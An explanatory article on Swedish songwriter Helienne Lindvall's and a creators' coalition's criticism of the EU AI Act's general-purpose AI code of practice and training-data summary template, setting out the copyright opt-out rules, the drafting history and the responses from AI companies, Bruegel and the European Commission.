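# Helienne Lindvall's criticism of the EU general-purpose AI code of practice

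## The law, the two disputed documents and Lindvall's role

Helienne Lindvall is a Swedish songwriter and the president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA), a Brussels-based federation of composers' and songwriters' organisations. In 2025 she criticised how the European Commission was turning the copyright provisions of the AI Act into working rules. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since August 2024. It places special duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In July 2025 the Commission published two documents that spell out what those duties mean for copyright and training data: a code of practice, and a template for companies to summarise what they trained their models on. Lindvall and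 a changing coalition of organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers argued that the two documents betrayed the Act.

ECSA's board first elected Lindvall president on 14 February 2022, according to ECSA's announcement at the time. ECSA (2025) reported her re-election in late March 2025, alongside a board with a three-year term. Before becoming president, she worked as a session singer and recording artist, signed publishing deals with BMG and Universal in Scandinavia, and wrote two music-industry columns for the Guardian, according to ECSA's *Helienne Lindvall* profile.

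The alliance has 59 member organisations representing more than 30,000 professional composers and songwriters in 28 countries, according to ECSA's *Activity report* (2025). They write pop songs, concert music and film scores. The EU pays part of ECSA's costs through its Creative Europe programme. In her foreword to the report, Lindvall wrote that today's generative models "have been trained in full opacity on creators' works", without consent, credit or compensation.

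Those are Lindvall's own words, but much of the criticism in 2025 came in joint letters that ECSA signed alongside organisations with other interests, and some came from coalition members speaking only for themselves. A joint letter shows what all its signatories could accept, so it is weaker evidence of what Lindvall herself thinks on any given point.

### Two duties in Article 53

The AI Act's word for a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is "provider". Article 53(1) contains four duties for providers of general-purpose models. Two of them, in points (a) and (b), concern technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build products on a model. The quarrel with creators is about the other two, whose wording is on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

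- Under point (c), a provider must have a policy to comply with EU law on copyright and related rights. In particular, it must identify and respect any refusal of text and data mining by a rightsholder, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".
- Under point (d), a provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

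Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties in points (a) and (b) if their models pose no systemic risk, but points (c) and (d) still apply to them. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, a provider should follow the copyright policy duty wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. A songwriter in Stockholm therefore has a stake in how a company in California trains a model for the European market. However, that reach rests on a recital, and recitals explain and help interpret the articles of an EU law without creating duties of their own.

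Recital 107 matters more to the dispute because the Act doesn't define "sufficiently detailed" and the recital explains what the legislators meant. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reprints it in full. The summary is meant to help anyone with a legitimate interest, including copyright holders, to "exercise and enforce their rights" under EU law. It must also take due account of providers' trade secrets and confidential business information, and should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The recital's examples of what would be enough are a list of the main data collections used to train the model, such as large databases or archives, and a narrative explanation of the other sources.

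Both sides can cite the same sentence in support of their position. A songwriter who wants to enforce her rights needs to know whether her songs were in the training data, and a list of large datasets often won't tell her. But the recital's examples are collections rather than individual works. The law firm Slaughter and May, commenting on an early version of the template, read the recital to mean that a provider need not specify each copyrighted work. That seems the natural reading, and it fits with recital 108, under which the AI Office checks whether a provider has met the duty without examining the training data work by work. The recital does not settle how coarse a summary can be before it stops helping anyone enforce their rights, and most of the argument over the template has been about that.

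### Text and data mining and the opt-out

The copyright policy in point (c) refers to Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2019), usually called the 2019 copyright directive. The directive defines text and data mining as the automated analysis of digital information such as text, sounds, images or data. Since mining usually involves copying, and copying normally needs the rightsholder's permission, the directive created two exceptions. One is for scientific research by universities, other research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. The other, which is at issue here, is open to anyone, including companies.

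A songwriter might post a recording of a new song, with its lyrics, on her own website, where anyone can listen for free. An AI company's crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies what it finds, could then copy the song into the company's training data. Article 4 of the directive, headed *Exception or limitation for text and data mining*, allows the company to make that copy for text and data mining because the song was lawfully accessible, and to keep it for as long as the mining requires. The article does not require the company to ask her permission, notify her or pay her.

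The exception no longer covers the company's copying if she has expressly reserved her rights, which people in the debate call opting out. For material online, she has to do this by machine-readable means, and recital 18 of the directive mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions as ways of doing so. The company then needs her authorisation, as the European Commission's *Recital 105* page states, and she can refuse or ask for a fee. The opt-out has no effect against a university mining the song for scientific research under the other exception.

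So the default favours the company, and the songwriter has to act in a form that crawlers will recognise. The best-known method is robots.txt, a small file in which a website's operator lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. In a briefing for the European Parliament, *The European Union's AI code of practice*, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) noted that using robots.txt for copyright is controversial, because it was not designed for that purpose and rightsholders find its options too limited. They added that rightsholders had not agreed on a single replacement, and that one researcher had counted six other available standards. A songwriter whose music is on somebody else's platform has a further difficulty, because the platform controls the file.

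A more basic dispute is whether the exception covers the training of generative AI at all. ECSA and its partners questioned this in a joint statement in April 2024, before the AI Act had its final approval. Recital 105 of the Act weakens their case somewhat, because the legislators wrote that developers may use text and data mining techniques extensively to build such models, and went straight on to the directive's exceptions. But ECSA's doubt is about the directive, and a recital in the AI Act cannot widen an exception in another law.

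Point (c) of Article 53 obliges the company to respect the songwriter's opt-out, and point (d) is supposed to give her some way to check whether it did. Without a useful summary, she would mostly have to take the company's word for it, which is why the coalition cared so much about the form for that summary.

### A voluntary code and a compulsory template

The code and the template were part of the same package, and commentators often discuss them together, but they differ in who wrote them and what a company risks by ignoring them.

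Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office chose these experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, participants could comment in online meetings or in writing during each drafting round, and AI providers also had dedicated workshops with the chairs because the code was mainly addressed to them. ECSA criticised this process but also took part in it, submitting its views in September 2024 and joining Working Group 1, which dealt with transparency and copyright.

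Signing the code is voluntary. Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with its duties, and a provider that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing reduces paperwork and gives providers more legal certainty. A company can also sign only part of the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page explains that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate its compliance on copyright in some other way.

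The Commission's AI Office drew up the template itself. The independent experts might have been expected to deal with it, since Article 56 of the Act lists the training summary's level of detail among the subjects for a code of practice. The AI Office ran a public consultation from 30 July to 18 September 2024, which drew over 430 responses on general-purpose AI as a whole. It then showed its preliminary ideas to the participants in the code process, who had until 31 January 2025 to respond. The final version takes account of comments from 111 stakeholders, including rightsholders' organisations.

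The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template states that every provider must use it, whereas adherence to the code is voluntary. Meta, for example, refused to sign the code but must still publish a summary. A provider that fails to publish one risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Because of this difference, a weak template does more lasting damage to the creators' cause than a weak code. If the code is weak on copyright, signatories have promised less than creators hoped, but the duty in point (c) and the copyright directive still apply. The Act ties the summary to the template, so a provider can in practice omit whatever the template omits, unless a court finds that the template itself departs from the Act. However, the template also binds companies that would never have signed the code.

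### From the first draft to the start of the duties

The experts' first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and drew 354 written submissions. The second followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third was planned for the week of 17 February but came out on 11 March 2025. In the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), officials still expected a final code in May and said work on the template was going on "in parallel and independently". On 28 March, the day after Lindvall's re-election, ECSA and a broad coalition of rightsholders rejected the third draft.

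The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, and the Commission missed it. By then publishers, large technology companies and the US Mission to the EU had all criticised the text, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*. The publishers' association STM reported in *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the AI Office said it wanted to give more time for feedback "as requested by all stakeholders". Newman (2025) wrote in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July* that the Commission wanted to align the code with its forthcoming guidelines and to secure the support of the major AI companies while the US government was applying pressure. These reasons could all be true, but only the last would suggest to a songwriter that the delay was meant to benefit someone else.

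On 3 July a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Board, where the member states sit, was considering the end of 2025 for implementing the code, according to Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of businesses face wait for EU AI compliance guide* (2025). The Commission insisted, however, that the Act's own deadlines would hold. It published the final code on 10 July. The guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover followed on 18 July (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*), and the template came on 24 July. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment that the code was adequate.

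The duties in Article 53 began to apply the next day, 2 August 2025. By then, companies had had the final code for a little over three weeks and the template for nine days. The AI Office could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. If they cannot recover some of the information despite their best efforts, they may leave gaps as long as they say so and explain why.

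## What Lindvall and the creators' coalition objected to

### Lindvall's own case

Lindvall set out her own case on 20 August 2025, when the culture website Creatives Unite interviewed her as ECSA's president. The Commission had published the final code, the guidelines and the template in July, so she was judging finished documents, whereas the signatories of the earlier letters had been trying to change drafts. On 30 July, a broad coalition had already called the three documents a missed opportunity, in a statement that the visual artists' organisation EVA (2025) published.

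She called the three documents "toothless and disappointing". She said the code is voluntary and contains only weak commitments. The template asks companies for information so general that authors cannot tell from it whether a company used their works. The guidelines worried her most because she read them as placing music generators such as Suno and Udio outside the Act's general-purpose duties.

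If that reading is right, it matters more than her other two complaints. Suno and Udio produce songs on request, so they compete with songwriters more directly than a chatbot does. A company outside the rules would not need a copyright policy under Article 53 or a training summary, however good the code and the template were.

Lindvall gave no example of a weak commitment, but IPWatchdog's *European Musicians Object to Path of EU AI Act Implementation* contains one. In earlier drafts of the code, signatories would "commit" to keeping a detailed copyright policy up to date, whereas the final code only encourages them to publish a summary of their policy. The comparison isn't exact because maintaining a policy and publishing a summary are different tasks, but songwriters can read only what a company publishes.

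To show what was at stake, Lindvall cited a 2024 study by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, which forecast that music creators would lose 24% of their income, or €10 billion, by 2028, while the market for AI-generated music would grow to €16 billion. CISAC is a party to the dispute, and lost income would not by itself prove that the code falls short of the law. But the forecast does help explain why Lindvall nearly always mentions pay when she discusses transparency.

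In the interview, Lindvall said this lack of information leaves authors in a difficult position because, without credible rules, they can only go to court, which is slow and expensive. The following June, Lindvall (2026) connected the problem to the opt-out in *Opening keynote by Helienne Lindvall*, telling an ECSA conference that AI companies had scraped the entire history of music before songwriters had a fair chance to opt out, or even knew how. She said opting out is "practically impossible" for someone who works with co-writers, collecting societies, publishers and labels, and that if she managed it, she would have no way of knowing whether companies respected her refusal.

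A songwriter can technically refuse without knowing who has copied her work, but she needs to know that to check whether the refusal worked or to ask for payment for anything a company copied beforehand.

In the same speech Lindvall said that trade secrets "protect massive theft". She compared AI companies to a fast-food manufacturer that steals its ingredients, refuses to name them and leaves the farmers to prove the theft. She added that Coca-Cola may have a secret recipe but still has to show what went into each bottle and pay its suppliers. The Coca-Cola comparison works better for payment than for disclosure, because a bottle's label lists sugar but not the farm that grew it. The examples in recital 107 likewise do not extend to individual songs. Her point about the farmers is stronger, because songwriters have to prove copying that usually only the company knows about.

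ECSA's secretary general, Marc du Moulin, made a related complaint on the day the duties began to apply. Desmarais (2025), in *EU’s AI Act doesn’t do enough to protect artists’ copyright*, reported his view that companies were using artists' work while the artists still had no clear way to refuse. He also objected that the Act is not retroactive, which made everything companies had already scraped "a free lunch". That objection is fair on payment but less so on disclosure, because older models will eventually need a training summary too. Adriana Moscoso del Prado of GESAC, which represents authors' collecting societies, told Desmarais that some of her members had written to AI companies to opt out and obtain licences, but "there was no answer".

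Lindvall's preferred remedy in the interview was a draft report on copyright and generative AI by Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament. Voss rejected the use of the text and data mining exception for generative AI. He wanted providers to start paying immediately and proposed presuming that they had used protected works, which would shift the burden of proof to them. ECSA and 12 other organisations had lobbied the Parliament's legal affairs committee along similar lines on 19 June. In their letter, which Complete Music Update (2025) printed, they wrote that they had never known copyright exceptions "so unclear, so widely misused".

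None of Lindvall's known statements from 2024 or the first half of 2025 addresses a particular draft of the code. The closest is a remark from 25 March 2025, the day she moderated a panel on copyright and generative AI at ECSA's *Creators Conference 2025* in the European Parliament. CIAM's *ECSA Creators Conference* (2025) reports that she called for an implementation that "allows authors and other rightsholders to fully exercise their rights". One of her panellists, Dominick Luquer of the International Federation of Actors, was blunter. Complete Music Update's *Creative industries reject the EU’s new AI code of practice* (2025) reports that he told the conference there had been three drafts, "each worse than the previous one".

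Some of Lindvall's concerns also set her apart from her allies in the record industry. In the undated *Voices on Generative AI*, she says labels need consent from producers and writers before feeding their work into AI systems. In the 2026 speech, she complained that major labels were striking licensing deals with AI companies and that nobody knew whether songwriters would benefit. That complaint was unlikely to appear in a joint letter with the labels' own trade body.

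### The second draft: reasonable efforts and robots.txt

Two groups of organisations complained to the Commission about the December 2024 second draft. Sixteen organisations, most of them representing publishers, film producers and music companies, wrote to Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on 27 January 2025. GESAC signed that letter. ECSA instead signed the European Writers' Council's *Joint Letter by 15 authors' and performers' organisations* (2025), dated 19 February and sent to both Virkkunen and the culture commissioner, Glenn Micallef. Its signatories represent writers, musicians, actors, journalists, directors and other creative workers, and include no publishers' or record companies' associations.

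Both groups objected to what the second draft said about lawful access. The text and data mining exception covers only works to which a company has lawful access, so a company that trains on a pirated recording cannot rely on it, even if the company was careful. The draft would have signatories make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure that their access was lawful. Creators thought this turned a legal condition into a promise to try. The wording on websites known for piracy was even weaker, since the draft only encouraged companies to take them into account.

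The sixteen organisations in the January group also worried about datasets compiled by third parties, which many companies train on alongside what their own crawlers gather. The draft asked companies to make reasonable efforts to obtain assurances from the compiler. The group feared that a compiler in a country where EU rules are hard to enforce could offer a flimsy guarantee, which the AI company could then use to escape liability. ECSA's February letter doesn't mention third-party datasets, and the alliance didn't sign on to this objection until March.

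Both groups criticised the preference for robots.txt as a way to opt out. The January signatories said that rightsholders have to block crawlers one at a time and that the file cannot attach a refusal to the work. They also pointed out that neither the copyright directive nor the AI Act limits rightsholders to one technology. ECSA and its co-signatories called the preference "unacceptable discrimination" and said that rightsholders had unanimously objected to it in the first draft. Both groups had a good legal argument, because a company that checked only robots.txt would miss the other kinds of refusal that recital 18 of the copyright directive mentions.

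The draft also exempted small and medium-sized companies from some compliance indicators. Both groups objected because copyright law has no exemption for small firms. The authors and performers argued that a model's capacity should matter rather than the size of the company behind it. They found the leniency especially galling because individual artists, some of them small businesses themselves, carry a heavy administrative burden to protect their rights.

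The two letters differ on who would suffer from the low standard. The January signatories feared that companies would wrongly escape liability for infringement. In February, ECSA and its partners warned that small AI companies would believe themselves exempt and end up in court. The February argument is legally sounder, because a voluntary code cannot change the copyright directive, and a judge could still find that a company had infringed copyright even if it had made every effort the code describes. A soft code could still harm creators in practice if companies treated it as the standard to meet and few songwriters could afford to sue.

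The signatories of the February letter also questioned whether the text and data mining exception covers AI training at all, noting that several member states and academics had doubts. They asked for fair pay whenever authors and performers authorise the use of their works. The publishers and producers did not challenge the exception in January and wrote instead about building a licensing market and protecting their investment.

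Both groups found the AI Office's early version of the template inadequate. The January signatories judged it by whether a rightsholder could tell from a summary that a company had used her content. ECSA and its co-signatories added that nobody could use the template to check whether a company had obtained the content lawfully. They also complained that the AI Office's working method made it unclear who was taking part.

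### The third draft and the preference for no code

The two groups joined in rejecting the third draft, dated 11 March 2025. Their statement of 28 March, published as IMPALA's *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), had 38 signatories. Every organisation behind the January and February letters signed, as did seven others, including CISAC. The actors' federation signed as a whole this time, rather than through its European group.

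ECSA is on both IMPALA's list and the one that the performers' organisation AEPO-ARTIS (2025) published. The lists differ by one name. IMPALA's includes BIEM, which represents societies that license the reproduction of songs, while AEPO-ARTIS's includes the European Music Managers Alliance instead. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, ECSA attributes the statement to its usual coalition of 13 authors', performers' and creative workers' organisations, which understates how broad the group had become. In *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*, Meyer (2025) described the coalition as representing major copyright holders, a description that suits the record companies' federation IFPI better than ECSA, an alliance of songwriters.

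The signatories said the new draft had lowered the standard again. On lawful access, a company could comply by respecting technical barriers such as paywalls and making reasonable efforts to exclude a short list of piracy sites. If someone uploaded a stolen recording to an ordinary website that had no paywall and wasn't on the list, a crawler could copy it without breaching the draft, even though the upload was unlawful. The coalition argued that this approach misread the directive and ignored how pirated material circulates online. Its members were careful to write that lawful access is a condition of the mining exceptions "if they apply", which left room for ECSA's more basic doubt about whether the exceptions apply at all, in a text that publishers and record companies could also sign.

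They also complained that the draft weakened the checks on third-party datasets, and that robots.txt was still the only form of opt-out that companies had to recognise. The draft no longer required companies to show how they dealt with opt-outs, so a songwriter could opt out through robots.txt and never learn whether anyone had complied.

The signatories called the draft code's complaints procedure "an empty gesture". Companies had to let rightsholders lodge complaints, but according to the coalition these could concern only the code itself, and the draft did not specify how companies should resolve them.

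Not all of these objections support the claim that the draft "contravenes EU law". The directive makes lawful access a condition and does not make robots.txt the only valid opt-out, so the coalition could appeal to existing law on those points. But Article 53 does not expressly require companies to report publicly on how they handle opt-outs, and it doesn't mention a complaints procedure. On these points, the stronger argument is that a duty to respect opt-outs does little to serve its purpose if no one outside the company can check compliance. The coalition also asserted that meaningful disclosure would take "little technical or financial effort", but it offered no figures.

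The coalition concluded that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". The duties in Article 53 of the AI Act would apply with or without a code, so this position was less drastic than it sounds. The signatories feared that an official text would steer companies towards infringement, and they could reasonably prefer no guidance to bad guidance. Without a code, however, they would have given up any commitments that went beyond the wording of the Act, including a complaints contact that a later draft might improve.

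Individual coalition members varied in tone. Helen Smith of IMPALA repeated that having no code would be better, while John Phelan of the music publishers' body ICMP said the text needed "rigorous reworking" to win his industry's support. Complete Music Update also quoted Ioan Kaes of AEPO-ARTIS, who suspected that the code of practice of the "Order Of Bavarian Organ Grinders" contained more actual commitments than the EU's.

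### The "Stay True to the Act" campaign

After the March statement, the same organisations set up a task force and developed a campaign under the hashtag #StayTrueToTheAct, according to EVA. The coalition's main political argument, reflected in the hashtag, was that legislators had already given creators a right to transparency and the Commission was taking it back through the implementing documents. The Federation of Screenwriters in Europe's *Campaign on the AI Act* listed transparency, consent and remuneration as keywords.

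The first social media action, on 20 May 2025, coincided with an evening event at the European Parliament hosted by two of its members, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara. The code was still unfinished, so the coalition had time to influence it. IFPI's *Creators and industry leaders rally for faithful implementation of AI regulation* (2025) lists five prominent speakers at the event: Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, who is CISAC's president, and four executives from Universal Music France, the media group DPG and the publishers Actes Sud and Planeta. Anne-Sylvie Bameule of Actes Sud accused the Commission of proposing "fake AI transparency" that would let companies go on stealing books.

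Ulvaeus also led a delegation of creators that met the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, and Commissioner Micallef. The delegation argued that both the code and the template fell short of the Act's legal requirements, according to CISAC's *European creators led by Björn Ulvaeus (ABBA) meet top EU policymakers* (2025). Creatives Unite's *ABBA Icon* (2025) names several of the artists and officials who took part. Lindvall does not appear in any of these three accounts.

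On 15 July, 31 artists posted videos urging the Commission to stay true to the Act. IPWatchdog reported that they included Justyna Steczkowska, Poland's entry in that year's Eurovision Song Contest, and that some said they used AI in their own work. More than half were Portuguese, according to *Portuguese artists launch European movement for more regulation of artificial Intelligence* (Rodrigues, 2025). Pedro Abrunhosa, one of the Portuguese musicians, refused to let companies use his music to "train the parrot of generative artificial intelligence". The videos came five days after the final code, too late to change it, but the Commission had not yet published the guidelines or the template.

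Accounts of who ran the campaign vary. Rodrigues credits IFPI with launching it. Complete Music Update's *EU is watering down AI protections say musicians* (2025) attributes the videos to a consortium and names seven of its members, without mentioning ECSA. Danish rightsholders joined the campaign in September and asked their government, which then held the EU presidency, to press for a revision of the code and the template. The clearest evidence of ECSA's involvement is Rettighedsalliancen's *The Danish EU Presidency should ensure that the EU AI Act provides* (2025), which lists ECSA among the organisations that launched the campaign, alongside IFPI, GESAC and associations of publishers and film producers. That fits EVA's account, since ECSA had signed the March statement. Lindvall's alliance therefore took part in the campaign, but there is no evidence that she coined its slogan or appeared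 at its events.

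## How AI companies, the Commission and others answered

### Duties the Act does not contain

The creators' campaign accused the Commission of taking back what legislators had granted, while AI companies said it had added duties beyond those legislators agreed to. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), used the copyright policy as an example of how far apart they were. Rightsholders wanted strict technical measures on the use of their works in training, and providers wanted more freedom. The service considered the law uncertain enough that the code could have taken either approach.

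The companies' legal argument starts from Article 53, which requires a copyright policy but specifies little about its contents. In their view, the experts the AI Office chose to explain this duty have no mandate to expand it. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign can expect more inspections, so any extra requirements in it put pressure on them too.

The technology trade association CCIA Europe made this case on 10 July, the day the final code came out. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), policy manager Boniface de Champris said the copyright section "has worsened". He said three measures went beyond the Act's remit: procedures for handling complaints, special requirements for search engines, and "vague processes" for developing new ways to opt out. In his view, companies that signed would be worse off than those that refused.

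De Champris was right that Article 53 doesn't mention complaints. His objection to work on new opt-outs is weaker, because under the article companies should use state-of-the-art technologies to respect opt-outs. He also called the measures new, although the third draft already had a provision on search engines and a complaints procedure, which the creators' coalition had dismissed as an empty gesture.

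BSA (2025), which represents the business software industry, was more positive on the same day. It praised the final code for protecting trade secrets better, giving companies more flexibility and staying closer to the scope of the Act. It also welcomed a reference to the copyright directive and its "well-crafted and balanced" text and data mining exception. ECSA doubts that this exception covers generative AI. The code cannot settle that question, but companies benefit when an official text takes the exception as its starting point. BSA said some provisions still concerned it but did not name them.

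Google signed despite its reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said the final version was better than the early drafts but warned that "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. The worry about trade secrets is understandable, since a rival that knew a company's sources and their proportions could copy them without paying for the experiments used to choose them. Google gave no example of a departure from copyright law. Creators had made the same accusation about the third draft, but they meant that it demanded too little. Google also said AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034, a figure that does not measure the cost of the code.

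Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Kroet (2025) in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He predicted that it would "throttle" the development and deployment of the most advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them. The remarks Kroet quotes do not single out any measure, on copyright or anything else. In May, Kroet reported in *'Thank you for the copyright'* that Kaplan had said in February that Meta would not sign the text as it then stood.

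Like American companies, twelve associations from Europe's digital sector complained about the burden. They called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and found its reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Creators had rejected the same draft as worse than no code.

### Who signed

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code.

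| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

The number of signatures casts doubt on CCIA Europe's claim that signing was a disadvantage. But it doesn't show that companies were happy with the copyright chapter, because they had other reasons to sign. In its questions and answers on the code, the European Commission promised that during the first year, the AI Office would assume good faith if a signatory had not carried out all its commitments straight away, and would not accuse it of violating the Act.

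Suno and Udio, the music generators that Lindvall named in her interview, are not on the code's list of signatories, and neither company has promised to follow the copyright chapter.

### Bruegel's economic argument

The Brussels economics think tank Bruegel went further than the companies and argued that the copyright directive itself was the problem. Bruegel's *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright*, published on 25 March 2025, accepts that models should not reproduce protected works and that companies should train only on content they can lawfully access, but it objects to the opt-out.

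The argument assumes that models improve with more training data. Bruegel estimated that opt-outs already covered 25% to 30% of online content, and the share was rising. A company that respects them must therefore either train a worse model or buy licences. It can negotiate with a few large publishers, but not with millions of small rightsholders, since finding and bargaining with each one may cost more than the licence is worth. Start-ups cannot afford the fees, so licensing would also reduce competition. Most creators would earn nothing because companies would leave their work out, and Europeans would get worse models. Bruegel added that creators lose nothing economically when a company uses their work only for training.

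In September, Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) put more weight on international competition. Japan has a copyright exception for AI training, and American courts seemed to be moving towards treating training as a permissible use. The paper argued that developers would not retrain their models to satisfy European rules, so the EU would have to relax its law or risk losing access to the best models. Bruegel proposed borrowing from patent law, under which anyone may study a published invention but only the patent holder may reproduce it commercially. AI models could learn from anything legally accessible, and copyright law would restrict them only if their output was too similar to an original.

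Creators answered that companies could get the data by paying for it. Björn Ulvaeus told a parliamentary committee in May that it was "false and dangerous" to claim that AI depended on weaker copyright. According to CISAC, his delegation to Brussels wanted the Act to lead to "a functioning licensing market". ECSA's Marc du Moulin and GESAC's Adriana Moscoso del Prado suggested to Desmarais that the Commission could require AI companies to negotiate blanket or collective licences with artists' groups. A company would then make one agreement with a collecting society instead of thousands with individual songwriters.

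Bruegel replied in September that collective licensing only moves the problem to collecting societies, which would have to work out how much each work had contributed and would set different rules and prices in different countries. That is a serious obstacle to dividing up the money, but much less of one to supplying the data, because a company with a blanket licence could start training while the society's members argued about their shares. Music is also better placed than most of the web, since songwriters already have collecting societies to negotiate for them. But Lindvall's own account of how many co-writers, publishers and labels can be involved in one song suggests that licensing would not be simple.

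The claim that training does no economic harm is the least convincing step for a songwriter. Lindvall fears that generated songs will take royalties from human writers, and a generated song can do that without resembling any existing one. Bruegel's patent-style rule would not protect her in that case. Bruegel also wrote in September that the newest models rely more on synthetic data, which AI models generate, so protected works matter less for training. If so, respecting opt-outs should do less harm to European AI than Bruegel implied in March.

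Bruegel's September analysis supports Lindvall on one point, saying that a "subtle weakening of copyright enforcement" allowed most major developers to sign the code. This support carries more weight because Bruegel wants looser copyright rules and has no reason to overstate the creators' case. However, its main example is that companies need to list only the most relevant websites they scraped. That rule comes from the template, which every provider must use whether or not it signs the code, so it cannot explain why developers signed.

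### The Commission's defence

The Commission gave AI companies and creators largely the same answer about the code. The code was a voluntary tool written by independent experts that, according to the Commission's questions and answers, "does not impose obligations" and neither creates new duties nor extends existing ones. Companies could therefore ignore it and comply with the law in another way. Creators could take some comfort that the code could not weaken existing law.

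The Commission also pointed to the level of participation, counting over 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Its press release listed rightsholders among the contributors. In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), the creators' coalition described its involvement as extensive and detailed, but said the results failed to address its core concerns. The Commission's figures show that creators could take part, but not how much weight the experts gave their views.

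The AI Office appointed the experts, so their independence does little to separate the Commission from the code. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen described the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" when she invited providers to sign, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A songwriter such as Lindvall might reasonably question whether her needs were given equal weight.

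The European Commission had to defend the template differently because it wrote the template itself and made it compulsory. In the explanatory notice, it accepted that rightsholders need information about training data to exercise their fundamental right to intellectual property and to seek a remedy in court. But the Act requires a summary, which under recital 107 should not be technically detailed, so the Commission concluded that it could not make companies list individual works. The AI Office (2025) had already given the same reading of the recital in slides it presented in January, so this was not a last-minute concession.

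The Commission then weighed transparency against trade secrets, which it is also bound to protect. It called the result "a careful balancing exercise" and varied the amount of detail required by source. Public datasets require the most detail, since information about them is already public. Licensed data require little because, the Commission reasoned, the rightsholders are parties to the licensing agreements and know what they agreed to. This reasoning fits a record company that negotiates its own deal, but a songwriter may know little about an agreement her label or publisher signs. Lindvall made this complaint about the major labels' AI deals.

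According to the European Commission, the summaries will help rightsholders assess which types of content a company used and how far it met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. For more specific information, the notice refers them to voluntary disclosure, mediation and existing legal remedies. One such remedy is Article 8 of the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, which lets a court order the disclosure of certain information during infringement proceedings. That could help a songwriter who has already gone to court, but Lindvall objected to creators having to go to court at all.

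In August 2025 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied to the criticism from ECSA and GESAC. He told Desmarais that AI providers must respect rightsholders during text and data mining, and that the parties could settle any infringement privately. He said the Act "in no way affects existing EU copyright laws". This is correct, and it should reassure anyone who feared that the code would legalise infringement. But Regnier did not address du Moulin's complaints about opting out and past scraping. A private settlement also requires a company willing to talk, and some of GESAC's members had not found one.

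### Benifei, Voss and the final code

Some of the Parliament's negotiators had doubts about the code long before it was finished. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, told colleagues in February 2025 that he had "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data in the second draft, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. In March he, Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had also worked on the Act, and other negotiators signed a letter urging Virkkunen to reject, if necessary, any code that failed to protect society against systemic risks (Benifei, Artigas and colleagues, 2025).

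On 9 July, the day before the code was published, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that members of the European Parliament from several parties had sent the Commission written questions. They objected to "the last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and to weaker rules on assessing and reducing risks. Andrews names Benifei and Voss among them. The group also asked why the Commission had not consulted the Parliament on such significant changes when most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft.

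After the code was published, Benifei told Andrews's publication that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He said providers had also won important concessions, so they had "no excuse not to uphold the Code". Voss, however, wrote on LinkedIn that the group still felt the code narrowed the scope of the Act and created legal uncertainty.

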